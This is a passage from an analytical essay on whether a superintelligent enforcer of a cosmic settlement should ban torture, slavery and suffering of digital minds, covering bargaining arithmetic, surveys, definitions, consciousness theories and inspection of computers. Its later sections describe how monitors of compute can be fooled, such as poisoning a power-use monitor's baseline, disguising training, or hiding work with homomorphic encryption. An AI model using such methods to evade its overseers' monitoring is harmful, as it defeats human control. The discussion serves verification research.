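Besides galaxies, the other parties could offer a selfish party a guarantee that its territory will be safe from every rival for as long as the enforcer lasts. If they refuse to guarantee its boundaries unless it also accepts a torture ban, signing may be its best choice. This works only if the others would rather have no settlement than one without the ban, or can make the selfish party believe so. A party confident of winning a war would have less reason to accept the ban.

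An enforcer does more to keep a settlement stable than to help the parties reach one. Once the parties have signed, Alice has no way to carry out her threat, and the others don't need to keep punishing her. But before they sign, she can still make threats during the talks, such as promising to torture a trillion minds if the others refuse her terms and the settlement fails.

The ban would also cover only some of the things people hate. Alice could threaten to fill her territory with blasphemous monuments to upset a devout party, or to grind up a beautiful planet to upset an environmentalist. Stopping every such threat would require banning everything that any party detests, and few parties would agree to that.

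### When a ban is worth the risk

A rough inequality brings these considerations together. A ban is worth adding if

*p* × *r* × *s* > *c* + Δ × *L*

The left side is the harm the ban prevents. Here *p* is the share of resources that people would use to cause suffering without the ban, and *r* is the value the future loses per unit of resources used this way, relative to the value of a unit put to good use. The variable *s* is the fraction of the suffering that the ban would prevent.

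The right side is the loss from the ban. *c* is the share of the future's value lost to enforcement, including the value of any worthwhile research the ban stops. Δ is how much the ban raises the chance that the parties reach no settlement, and *L* is the share of the future's value they would lose in that case. The formula is an approximation that works best when Δ is small.

Suppose *p* is 0.0001, *r* is 100 and *s* is 0.9. The ban then prevents a loss of 0.009, or 0.9% of the value of the future. If *c* is 0.002, this leaves 0.007 to weigh against the risk of failure. If having no settlement would halve the value of the future, so that *L* is 0.5, the ban is worth adding as long as Δ is below 0.014. These figures are made up, so the table changes them one at a time to show which disagreements matter most.

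| Change to the example | Largest acceptable Δ |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.014 |
| Suffering counts no more than equal happiness (*r* = 2) | None, since the ban costs more than it prevents |
| Cruelty is a hundred times rarer (*p* = 0.000001) | None, for the same reason |
| Suffering is ten times more common (*p* = 0.001) | 0.176 |
| Enforcement is twenty times cheaper (*c* = 0.0001) | 0.018 |
| Failure would destroy all the value of the future (*L* = 1) | 0.007 |

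On the symmetric view, *r* is 2, the sum of one unit of happiness lost and one unit of suffering gained. Someone with this view might reject a ban that a person who gives more weight to suffering would accept even at considerable risk, so the two are good candidates for a moral trade.

The rarer case matches the thousand cruel territories in a billion, if each devotes all its resources to cruelty. The ban isn't worth adding in that case because enforcing it would use up 0.2% of the future's value, which is a lot to give up to prevent something so rare. But *c* should include only the additional value given up to enforce the ban. That might be very little, because the enforcer has to inspect large computers for weapons anyway and could look for torture at the same time. If *c* were 0.00001, the ban would be worth adding as long as it raised the chance of failure by less than about one in 6,000.

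Besides requiring equipment, extensive surveillance would make the future less valuable to people who prize privacy or self-determination, as Forethought admits. If the search for cruelty extended to small private computers that the enforcer would otherwise ignore, *c* could be much larger.

The clause model gives some idea of Δ. If 20 parties each accept a ban with probability 0.99, the chance that at least one objects is 0.18. If every objection ended the talks, Δ would also be 0.18, well above the 0.014 or so at which the ban in the original example stops being worth adding. Each party would have to accept the ban with a probability of about 0.9993 to bring Δ down to that level. But if the parties can usually drop the ban or buy off the objector, the ban is still worth proposing as long as the talks collapse in no more than about one in thirteen of the cases where someone objects. At an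 acceptance probability of 0.95, the limit is about one in forty-six.

How the parties negotiate may matter more than how popular the rule is. If they first agree on the boundary rules and then try to add a ban, they lose only the ban if someone objects. But a selfish party whose territory is already safe has less reason to accept anything further.

Two of the quantities are harder to pin down than the formula suggests. Failed talks could lead to enormous suffering, because rivals in a war might carry out their threats. So even someone who cares only about preventing suffering can't ignore Δ, however large *r* is. If a ban attracts more signatories than it drives away, Δ is negative, which counts in the ban's favour.

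### What people think now

Hardly anyone would publicly defend torturing or enslaving human beings, and almost every government has formally renounced both. People disagree much more about digital minds, which could make up most of the inhabitants.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. One in five thought some AI systems were already sentient.

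A ban on creating sentient AI is more popular than a ban on torturing it, but would make a settlement much harder to reach. It would prevent anyone from torturing sentient AI, but it would also stop parties from filling their territories with happy digital people. Parties that want to do this would lose nearly everything they hoped to gain, and the others might be unable to compensate them. A ban on torturing digital minds would require them to give up almost nothing.

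Experts are divided as well. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far weaker than for protecting animals or the environment.

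Neither survey measures how a party would behave in negotiations. Respondents were not giving up any territory, and governments or companies may sign agreements that their citizens or employees would reject. Still, 38% support for legal rights suggests that a long list of inhabitants' rights would be harder to agree on than a ban on torture.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already adopted a narrow rule against cruelty to AI. In October 2026 it announced that it would forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The rule took effect on 12 November. It applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Such a narrow rule restricts most users very little, but the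 parties to a settlement could not copy the research exemption without deciding whether it covers the historians at Cannae.

Even so, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, opposes the idea behind the rule. He argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he has also called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

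Suleyman does not want to be cruel to anyone. But a party that shared his view that software is lifeless would think a ban on torturing digital minds protected nobody, and might fear that it would make AI more dangerous. It could probably accept the ban in return for a small concession if the ban clearly left its ordinary computing alone. If the wording was vague enough that an enforcer might one day shut down the party's data centres to protect software, the party would ask for much more or refuse to sign.

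## Whether torture, slavery and suffering can be defined tightly enough to enforce

A party worried about its data centres will want to read the exact wording of a ban before signing, and nobody has written that wording yet. The space plan of Kokotajlo and colleagues lists some questions that advanced ASIs would have to answer before finishing the bans on torture and slavery. One is what counts as a negatively valenced experience, meaning one that feels bad to whoever has it. Another is whether anything excuses such an experience, such as its being necessary for a strongly positive life.

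Forethought warns that a code that is too broad may close off moral and social progress, and that people will find a way around the letter of one that is too narrow. A badly worded ban may therefore forbid harmless lives or permit atrocities, and wording that reduces one danger often increases the other.

### Drafting the ban on torture

The United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as severe pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts on a person, for a purpose such as punishment or getting a confession, with the involvement or consent of a public official. The historians who simulate Cannae could dispute almost every part of this definition by arguing that software is not a person, that they want an accurate battle rather than pain, and that the simulated Carthaginians inflict the wounds.

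Even the word "severe" leaves room for argument. In 2002, lawyers at the United States Department of Justice advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the advice two years later, though the wording of the law had not changed. A party with a superintelligent lawyer could exploit this kind of vagueness much further.

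If the drafters removed the conditions about purpose, intention and officials, and wrote that nobody may cause severe suffering to any mind, the rule would forbid the simulation of Cannae. It would also forbid leaving a husband who will be heartbroken, and perhaps having children, since most people suffer severely at some point. Knutsson and Vinding's example of such suffering is someone whose entire family has just been murdered. Losing a family to illness might hurt as much, but nobody would call it torture.

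The drafters therefore need exceptions. The one in the space plan would let parents have children who will sometimes suffer, but the historians could use it too. They could simulate each legionary from birth, give him a happy childhood on a farm, and argue that he would never have existed without the battle. One reader of the plan thought the exception might even allow simulating people who suffer if the simulation produced a useful prediction.

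The historians' argument fails on the stronger suffering-focused views. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes theories on which wellbeing consists only in the absence of suffering or other bad things, so the happy childhood could not make up for the legionary's death. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most people would not accept a few minutes of torture in exchange for an equally long emotional event of any other kind. This claim is weaker because it leaves open whether thirty happy years could outweigh one terrible afternoon.

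A narrower exception would excuse suffering only if the sufferer could not have had a good life without it. The historians would fail this test, because they could give the legionary his farm and leave out the battle. But parents with advanced technology might also fail it if they could have designed a child who would never feel severe pain, but chose to have a child in the ordinary way instead.

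### Which computations feel anything

All these drafts assume that the simulated soldiers feel something. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed investigating whether an AI is conscious by checking its design for 14 "indicator properties" drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so one indicator is a component that broadcasts information in this way. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

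The method depends on computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Bostrom assumed a narrower form of this view. Some scientists reject computational functionalism. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters argue that an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly and feel nothing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive.

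The table applies four theories to two versions of a simulated legionary. In the first, an ordinary computer reproduces his whole brain. In the second, a simpler program plans, speaks and fights as he would.

| Theory | What experience requires | Whole brain on an ordinary computer | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Information broadcast to many specialised processes | Feels | Feels if its design includes such a workspace |
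| Higher-order theories | A system that represents its own mental states | Feels | Feels if it represents its own states in the right way |
| Integrated information theory | Hardware whose parts form a highly unified whole | Does not feel | Does not feel |
| Biological theories | A living body, or something very like one | Probably does not feel | Probably does not feel |

A ban on "conscious suffering" would mean different things to parties with different theories of consciousness. A party that accepted integrated information theory could simulate the battle of Cannae a million times on ordinary chips and believe that nobody had suffered, yet object if a neighbour simulated a single legionary on hardware wired like a brain. Writing one theory into the treaty would make the ban more precise, but if that theory were false, the enforcer would make the same mistake in every territory.

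Indicators would not settle what the ban covers even if everyone accepted functionalism. They concern consciousness in general, and a mind could have all 14 without feeling any pain. Engineers could also use a published list to decide what to remove. The historians could redesign the soldiers without a global workspace, which would end their suffering if global workspace theory is right. If the theory is wrong, the soldiers might suffer as before, and the enforcer would have one less reason to suspect it.

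### The mind that gladly consents

The drafters might try to avoid some of these questions by relying on consent. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) imagines each person receiving a private utopia built by an AI called an Advocate, which acts on what that person would want after reflection. The rules forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Thomas Cederborg, a commenter, described a way around these rules, assuming that an enforcer applied them perfectly and that every new mind also had to consent enthusiastically to its own creation.

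In his example, Bob does not want to hurt anyone, but he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, and Steve is a heretic. Bob's Advocate may not touch Steve, so it designs "OldSteve", the person Steve would have become under certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he gladly agrees to be created. Nobody tortures him, but once created he suffers terribly because of the way his mind works. Bob's Advocate can make many copies of him and keep them alive for a very long time. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified.

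Roko first replied that the AIs checking for aggression could be as powerful as the Advocates. But this does not help, because the Advocate breaks no rule for them to enforce. Several other remedies came up in the exchange:

- **Informed consent.** The enforcer could tell each new mind about the outside world and offer it a way out, as in Alexander's archipelago. OldSteve already has all the information he needs, and would refuse.
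- **A limit on misery.** Roko suggested backing up informed consent with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. This would catch OldSteve if he suffers most of the time, but his designer could add enough pleasant years to bring him under the limit.
- **Paying to block a computation.** Anyone could stop a computation by giving up as many resources as its owner spends on it, and both sides' resources would be destroyed. Cederborg replied that ten people with modest needs could spend nine of their ten shares shutting down nine people they disliked, and live comfortably on the last. Steve also could not pay to stop something he did not know about.
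- **A say over other people's AIs.** Cederborg's own suggestion was to give each person influence over which preferences about them an AI adopts. Steve could then prevent Bob's Advocate from wanting to punish him. Roko thought this would cause more conflict, and it would not help the soldiers at Cannae, since the historians have no wish to hurt them.

The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins argues in *Subjectivists Should Say* that an unpleasant sensation is bad for someone unless that person likes or values it. Her view suggests a more exact rule. OldSteve values having been created, but he need not value the pain, so the enforcer could ask him about the pain itself. A designer could get around this rule too by making a penitent who treasures his agony as a gift from God. On Hawkins's view, the agony might then be good for him.

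To exclude the penitent, the rule would have to depend on where his attitude came from. A monk who fasts after years of reflection seems different from a mind that somebody built to love pain. But every created mind gets its first attitudes from its maker, and children get many of theirs from their parents. Roko concedes there is no hard boundary between unwisely consenting to torture and willingly submitting to something painful.

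### Drafting the ban on slavery

Slavery is somewhat easier to define, because the definition can refer to what an owner can do without mentioning what anyone feels. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines it as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any of the powers of ownership. The historians can copy, pause, sell or delete a legionary, so they exercise these powers even if they never give him an order. But loving parents who keep their digital daughter on their own computer and make backups in case of an accident might exercise the same powers.

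If the drafters defined slavery as forced labour instead, the historians would have a better defence. The 1930 Forced Labour Convention exempts compulsory military service, and most of the Romans at Cannae were conscripts. The historians could add that the soldiers were working for Rome.

The drafters could also list rights that every mind must have. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, mainly so that humans and AIs have less reason to fight. A slavery ban could forbid anyone to keep a mind without these rights. Checking whether a mind had them on paper would be fairly easy, but a legionary who believed he was living in 216 BC could have all three and never use them. A simulated dog could not use them either, so the rule would forbid keeping a digital pet unless it provided guardians for simple minds.

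A right to make contracts also raises the question of whether people may sign away their freedom. Nozick would allow it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* points out that people today cannot sell themselves into slavery, even voluntarily. A ban on slavery would therefore need to limit the length of labour contracts, perhaps to ten years. The exact limit would be arbitrary, but a party could easily tell whether it was complying.

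### Limits on the amount of suffering

If astronomical suffering were defined by a numerical limit for each territory, owners could cause more of it by acquiring more territories. Suppose the parties allow each territory one million hours of agony. About 50,000 Romans died at Cannae, and if each spent three hours in agony, one simulation of the battle would contain 150,000 hours. Historians could run the simulation six times in one territory without exceeding the limit, or six thousand times if they owned a thousand territories.

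The parties could close that gap by limiting the total for each party, though a party might then divide itself in two. They would also have to specify whether to count hours as the soldiers experienced them or as an outside clock measured them. A computer that ran the soldiers a million times faster than a human brain would get through three hours of agony in about a hundredth of a second. If the historians recorded every step of one battle and played the recording back, the parties would have to decide whether the soldiers suffered again.

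A limit on the share of each life spent in misery leads to stranger results. If the simulation covers only the twelve hours around the battle, a soldier who spends three of them in agony is miserable for a quarter of his existence. If the historians simulate him from birth and he dies at thirty, those three hours are about a thousandth of one percent of his life. With enough computing power, they could pass almost any such test by simulating more of his life, without making his death any less painful.

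The parties might instead require that each life be good overall, but they would then need to know where good lives end and bad ones begin. *Better than Nothing* explains that comparing the total wellbeing of populations of different sizes requires a zero point, which philosophers commonly set at the wellbeing of a neutral life. It treats the definition of a good or bad life as an unsolved puzzle. An enforcer could permit wretched lives by setting the zero point too low, or forbid lives that people were glad to have by setting it too high.

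Numerical limits mostly err by permitting atrocities, because a party may cause suffering up to the limit and can exploit the way the enforcer counts it. They are still useful against the largest disasters, since a party that ran a trillion battles would exceed any plausible limit however the enforcer counted the suffering.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 90 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving dangerously, leaves more of that to be decided when someone judges a particular case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules tend to be better for conduct that happens often.

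When a clever opponent wants to evade precise rules, the rules usually err by permitting atrocities. Cederborg compares the drafters of such rules to people trying to keep an AI in a box when it wants to get out. They may close every gap a human could find, but the AI can find others. Precise rules can also forbid harmless conduct, as the slavery ban did with the digital daughter's backups, but the people affected can see this in advance and ask for an exception.

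A settlement could instead set a broad standard, such as a ban on cruelty, and leave hard cases to a judge. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests several ways to resolve ambiguities. A group of humans, AIs, or humans advised by AIs could decide, as courts do today. The watchman could also simulate a panel of people and do what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength.

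A human panel would probably permit too much at first. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that five techniques British forces had used on prisoners in Northern Ireland, including hooding, continuous noise and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 1999 the same court said that acts it had once classed as merely inhuman might count as torture in future. A panel could learn in the same way, but victims would suffer while it did. If the rules were instead set by a bargain in proportion to each party's strength, they would protect powerless victims only if some strong party cared about them.

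If the panel existed only as a simulation, its members could reflect for a thousand years before deciding. But a participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo and colleagues reported a common objection to such proposals, that people do not automatically identify with a self who has thought for that long and may have become alien to them. A party might sign a treaty against cruelty and later discover that the simulated panel considered its fishponds cruel.

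The enforcer itself could judge cases with far less effort than any court, which removes Kaplow's main reason for preferring rules. It could also answer questions in advance, so a party would know whether a simulation was legal before running it. Parties would still have to trust its judgement. One commenter on Neyman's proposal thought that an impartial judge who was hard to sway would allow fuzzier rules. But the commenter also noted that powerful people have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found some.

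A superintelligent judge could err in either direction, and the parties might not be able to predict which. It might conclude that the simulated soldiers feel nothing, or that every wilderness is an atrocity. Enforcers with different designs, which Forethought suggests as protection against shared flaws, might also disagree, so the same simulation could be legal in one galaxy and forbidden in the next. Forethought would probably oppose its whole scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code, and such guarantees are hard to give when the code requires them to prevent whatever is cruel.

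### Banning whole classes of computation

The parties could avoid most questions about feelings by banning a whole type of computation, such as detailed simulations of human brains. This would stop OldSteve, the simulation of Cannae and the ruler who torments copies of his rivals. Like a ban on sentient AI, it would also forbid happy digital people, including those in the peaceful simulated village.

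Roko raises the same problem with the example of a man who wants a volcano lair full of companions designed to adore him. If the enforcer forbids him to create them because their lives would be less than ideal, it also prevents lives they would have enjoyed. People disagree about whether that wrongs anyone, since the companions never exist, but the people who wanted to create them certainly lose something.

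Class bans therefore err by forbidding harmless lives, and how much error is acceptable depends on how bad the suffering might be. Suppose a program is worth 1 to its owner, but running it would cause harm of 1,000 if it can suffer. Someone who wants the best expected result should ban it whenever the chance that it can suffer is above 0.1%. If the harm would be only 2, the chance would have to be above 50%. Parties with different theories of consciousness, or different views about suffering, would ban very different classes of programs.

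Licences could soften both this ban and a ban on inflicting suffering. The petition *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards* asks for a similar rule today, one that would require justification and oversight for deliberately manipulating AI states that might matter for welfare. It responds to a project, described as an "AI torture chamber", that manipulated representations related to pain and pleasure inside language models. That project was itself an experiment on AI welfare, so an outright ban would have stopped research that might help people find out which systems can suffer.

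### When the worst cases are clear

A ban can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it covers. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. People may argue about bicycles and roller skates, but the rule still keeps out cars. Uncertainty about penitents and fishponds need not stop an enforcer from rescuing a copied human whose enemy keeps increasing his pain as he begs for it to stop.

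This reply works best against sadists, who want the suffering that is easiest to recognise. A ruler who had to replace his screaming victims with minds that gladly consented would lose much of what he wanted. The reply works less well against parties that cause suffering as a by-product, because they can redesign their computations until the case is unclear without losing anything they care about. It also helps little with digital minds unlike any animal, because even the worst cases may go unrecognised.

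Unclear definitions do make a ban less useful. In the bargaining example, a ban that prevented 90% of the suffering was worth adding if it raised the risk of a failed settlement by less than 0.014. If the enforcer acted only in clear cases and prevented 60%, that limit would fall to 0.008. The narrower ban would still be worth having, and it might frighten away fewer parties.

Even in an otherwise clear case, a party that believes software cannot feel will not recognise a screaming program as a victim. The treaty could stipulate that any detailed simulation of a human brain counts as a person for the purposes of the ban, and that nobody may, for any reason, subject such a person to extreme pain that the person wants to stop. Parties could accept this without agreeing on a theory of consciousness, just as people who disagree about when adulthood begins can accept a voting age of eighteen.

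This draft permits the peaceful village and forbids the simulation of Cannae, because the legionary's brain is simulated in detail and he wants the pain to stop. It does not protect OldSteve if he would refuse to have his pain removed, or any mind not modelled on humans.

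## What it takes to inspect a territory, and whether the power stays limited

A treaty that counts every detailed simulation of a human brain as a person can protect those simulations only if the enforcer can find out which computers are running them. An enforcer that polices only the boundaries between territories mostly looks for things bigger than a computer.

Even with perfect efficiency, accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 90% of the speed of light takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules. A digital mind as efficient as a human brain could run on that energy for about 180 million years. An enforcer that watched only power stations and factories would probably notice preparations for the launch, but it would miss a single mind in agony on a private computer.

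| Mandate | What the enforcer must find | What it must know about computers |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries only | Weapons, launches, rival superintelligences | Whether any large computer runs a dangerous AI or designs a weapon |
| Ban on astronomical suffering | Suffering on a vast scale | What the largest computers are computing |
| Bans on torture and slavery | A single victim | What every computer able to run a mind is computing |
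| Inhabitants' rights | A blocked request to leave, a hidden backup, an edited memory | What each mind is, and what its owner has done to it since its creation |

### What power use reveals

Andy's computers would look much the same from space whether they ran copies of Earl or blissful minds, but an enforcer inside the star system could put a sensor on each machine.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried this on a single Nvidia H200, an AI chip. They clamped a current sensor around its power cable and made 930 five-second recordings. From these, a program could tell with 97% accuracy whether the chip was training an AI model, running a finished one or doing something else. Training stands out because the chip's power use dips regularly, when it stops to update the model. When they disguised training by mixing small updates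 into ordinary use, the program caught it only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the dip raised this to at least 98%.

These measurements identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but not its content. Writing a poem and planning a murder can both be the work of a trained model. Similarly, a legionary asleep in his tent and one bleeding to death might run on the same brain simulation with different inputs, so power use alone would probably not tell them apart.

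Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a monitor that learned only from examples of permitted work and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded intervals that contained forbidden training, although it had been given no examples of such training. This approach would be useful to an enforcer that cannot foresee every kind of cruelty.

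But the owner can spoil the monitor by running forbidden work while the inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. When Kimpson added 18 intervals of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one disguised form of training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Historians who ran Cannae during the inspectors' first visit might teach a monitor to treat the battle as normal.

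Inspectors can expose some faults of this kind by showing the monitor a known violation and checking whether the alarm goes off. To test a torture monitor this way, they would need either a real victim or a stand-in they were confident felt nothing.

### Why reading the code may not settle it

The enforcer could instead read the programs themselves, but Rice's theorem limits this approach. The theorem implies that no procedure can answer a nontrivial question about what a program does and be correct for every program. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

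Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* with a program built to defeat its inspector. Suppose the historians write a program that contains a copy of the enforcer's inspection software. The program runs this software on its own code and then does the opposite of what the software predicts, so the prediction is always wrong. The program simulates a legionary if the software predicts it never will, and stops without simulating one if the software predicts it will.

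The inspector can avoid mistakes by sometimes declining to answer. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a checker that always finishes and gives calibrated answers must abstain on some programs. The enforcer would then need a policy for programs it cannot judge.

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory. Real computers have a finite number of possible states, so a larger computer could in principle check every state of a smaller one. But as Melo and colleagues point out, even a million bits of memory can be in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states, far too many to check. The enforcer could also watch each program as it ran and stop it when a legionary appeared. This requires no prediction, though the legionary might suffer briefly before the program stopped.

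Encryption could hide a computation even from an enforcer that watched every step. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the result of each step is encrypted too. *Representation biases* (2025) uses this to show that the patterns inside a system need not reveal what it is computing. If the historians ran Cannae this way and kept the key to themselves, the enforcer would see only numbers it couldn't interpret.

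The encrypted soldiers might still suffer. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) builds on a thought experiment by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to argue that if a digital mind can be conscious at all, encrypting it should make no difference while the key is nearby, because the encryption then hides nothing in practice and is just one more layer of software. Homomorphic encryption currently requires so much extra computation that simulating Cannae in secret would take far more computing power than simulating it openly, but a party with a galaxy's resources might do it anyway.

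### Making the owner prove it

The enforcer can get around these limits by refusing to let a program run until its owner shows that it is harmless. Rice's theorem rules out a test that works on every program, but people can still prove properties of many particular programs. Melo and colleagues suggest building programs from parts already proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

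*User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) explains that, because of Rice's theorem, no software for writing such proofs can be fully automatic, so the programmer has to help. A settlement could make that the owner's job. The rule would stop the historians' self-contradicting program, which nobody could prove harmless, and an encrypted program whose owner kept the key. But it would also stop harmless programs that nobody managed to prove harmless.

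A less demanding rule would require owners to declare what they run and let inspectors check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how rival states could do this for AI. They point out that an owner can cheat in four ways:

- **Declaring one program and running another.** The historians might say they are forecasting the weather. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Repeating three hours of Cannae would put the soldiers through it again, but a fraction of a second might be enough to recognise a brain.
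- **Declaring a forbidden program honestly and hoping that nobody notices.** To catch this, the inspectors need a test for the forbidden property, which brings back the problems of definition.
- **Running undeclared work on a known computer.** Sensors could reveal this if the extra work used enough power.
- **Keeping a secret computer.** The enforcer would have to track chips from the factory onwards, or control what they can run.

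For the last problem, Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof chips that refuse to run forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could prove a computation followed the rules without revealing its details, but notes that this would not show what data centres using other chips are doing. The enforcer would therefore have to license every factory able to make powerful chips. Current chips are also far from secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies, and manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after selling it.

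Inspectors with limited time could check a random sample of the declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a short digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The owner keeps the data, and an inspector who asks to check an item can use the fingerprint to tell whether the owner has altered it. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

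If only one record in a billion is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a trillion simulated battles than at finding one prisoner. The device also works mainly by keeping the results of secret work from getting out. That would frustrate a company hiding a valuable AI, but it wouldn't stop a ruler who torments copies of his rivals for pleasure, because he has no results to send out.

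### How much extra surveillance the bans need

The bans might add little surveillance on large computers, since a border guard has to inspect those anyway. Baker and colleagues observe that inspectors could use the same infrastructure to test declared work, whatever rules they are checking. Inspectors who already test for weapons designs can test for simulated brains by running another program on the same machines.

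Most of the extra surveillance comes from checking smaller computers. If the enforcer ignored any computer that draws less than a megawatt, a computer just under that limit could run almost 50,000 minds at 20 watts each. To be sure of finding a single victim, the enforcer would have to check every computer that draws at least 20 watts. Baker and colleagues limit their own proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, partly because checking smaller projects would mean intruding on consumer hardware.

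The difference would shrink if a superintelligence running on a household device could take over a star system and threaten the neighbours, because a boundary-only enforcer would then have to inspect household devices too. But such an AI would probably need factories before it could defeat the enforcer, and the enforcer could stop it at that point. Forethought hopes that the enforcer will need to watch only large-scale industrial technology, not every individual.

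Some of the rights an inhabitant might have would require less insight into minds than a torture ban. To enforce an exit right, the enforcer has to find each mind and ask whether it wants to leave, but does not have to judge what it feels. A right not to be altered would require much more insight than an exit right, because the enforcer would have to compare a mind with its earlier states and know who changed it.

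### An inspector that reports only violations

People may accept a search more readily if the searcher learns very little. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce rules agreed in advance about who may know what, when, and how they may use it. Their simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets its handler learn whether a suitcase contains explosives but nothing else about what's inside.

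Most inspections reveal more than they need to. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age at a bar also reveals their name and address. Cryptography can limit what an inspection reveals to the fact being checked. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a design in which both sides sign a plan stating which tests will run and which results will be released. They then send their encrypted private data to a secure computer that runs only that plan. In the settlement, a sealed checking program could examine the historians' computers and tell the armed part of the enforcer only whether they had broken a rule.

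This matters even more where the inhabitants are digital. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that machines have no right to privacy, so no machine is exempt from a check that reveals only the relevant facts. That is reasonable for a computer that designs weapons, but a computer that runs a digital mind holds that mind's memories and thoughts, and a search for hidden pain may have to go through all of them. A sealed program could keep what it found from everyone else, but some inhabitants would still object to a program reading their thoughts.

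Yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector may keep asking new questions. Thirty-three of them are enough to pick one person out of eight billion. The parties therefore have to fix the questions as well as the length of the answers. Trask and colleagues use the term "flow governance" for control over who may change such an arrangement. They also warn that these tools are morally neutral. For example, somebody could retrain a dog that sniffs suitcases to find banned books, and the owner of a suitcase could not tell.

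Forethought would not trust any present government with such surveillance, because technology that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI with a precisely specified job, and it cites structured transparency as a sketch of how this could work. It would probably oppose its own scheme without strong guarantees that the AI's job would stay narrow.

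Such a guarantee requires stating the code exactly. That is fairly easy for a rule that no probe may leave without an enforcer, but harder for Forethought's rule against astronomical suffering, which may therefore be the hardest part of the code to guarantee.

### Shared flaws and different levels of reliability

A guarantee could also be wrong, and identical enforcers would then fail in the same way everywhere. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every territory has a flawed enforcer. With ten independent designs, each guarding a tenth of the territories, the chance that all ten designs are flawed falls to one in 10<sup>20</sup>, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%.

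Whether using a variety of enforcer designs helps depends on the danger. If a flaw makes enforcers overlook cruelty, the expected share of unprotected territories is 1% with either one design or ten, but variety makes it very unlikely that every territory is unprotected. If the flaw lets someone trigger vacuum decay, a single failure could kill everyone, and using ten designs instead of one makes such a failure nearly ten times as likely.

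One way to reduce both risks is to put several designs in every star system and give them different voting rules for different dangers. For example, any one of three independent designs could be allowed to stop a physics experiment. If each misses 1% of the dangerous experiments, all three would miss only one in a million. They would also stop more harmless experiments, but avoiding vacuum decay is worth that.

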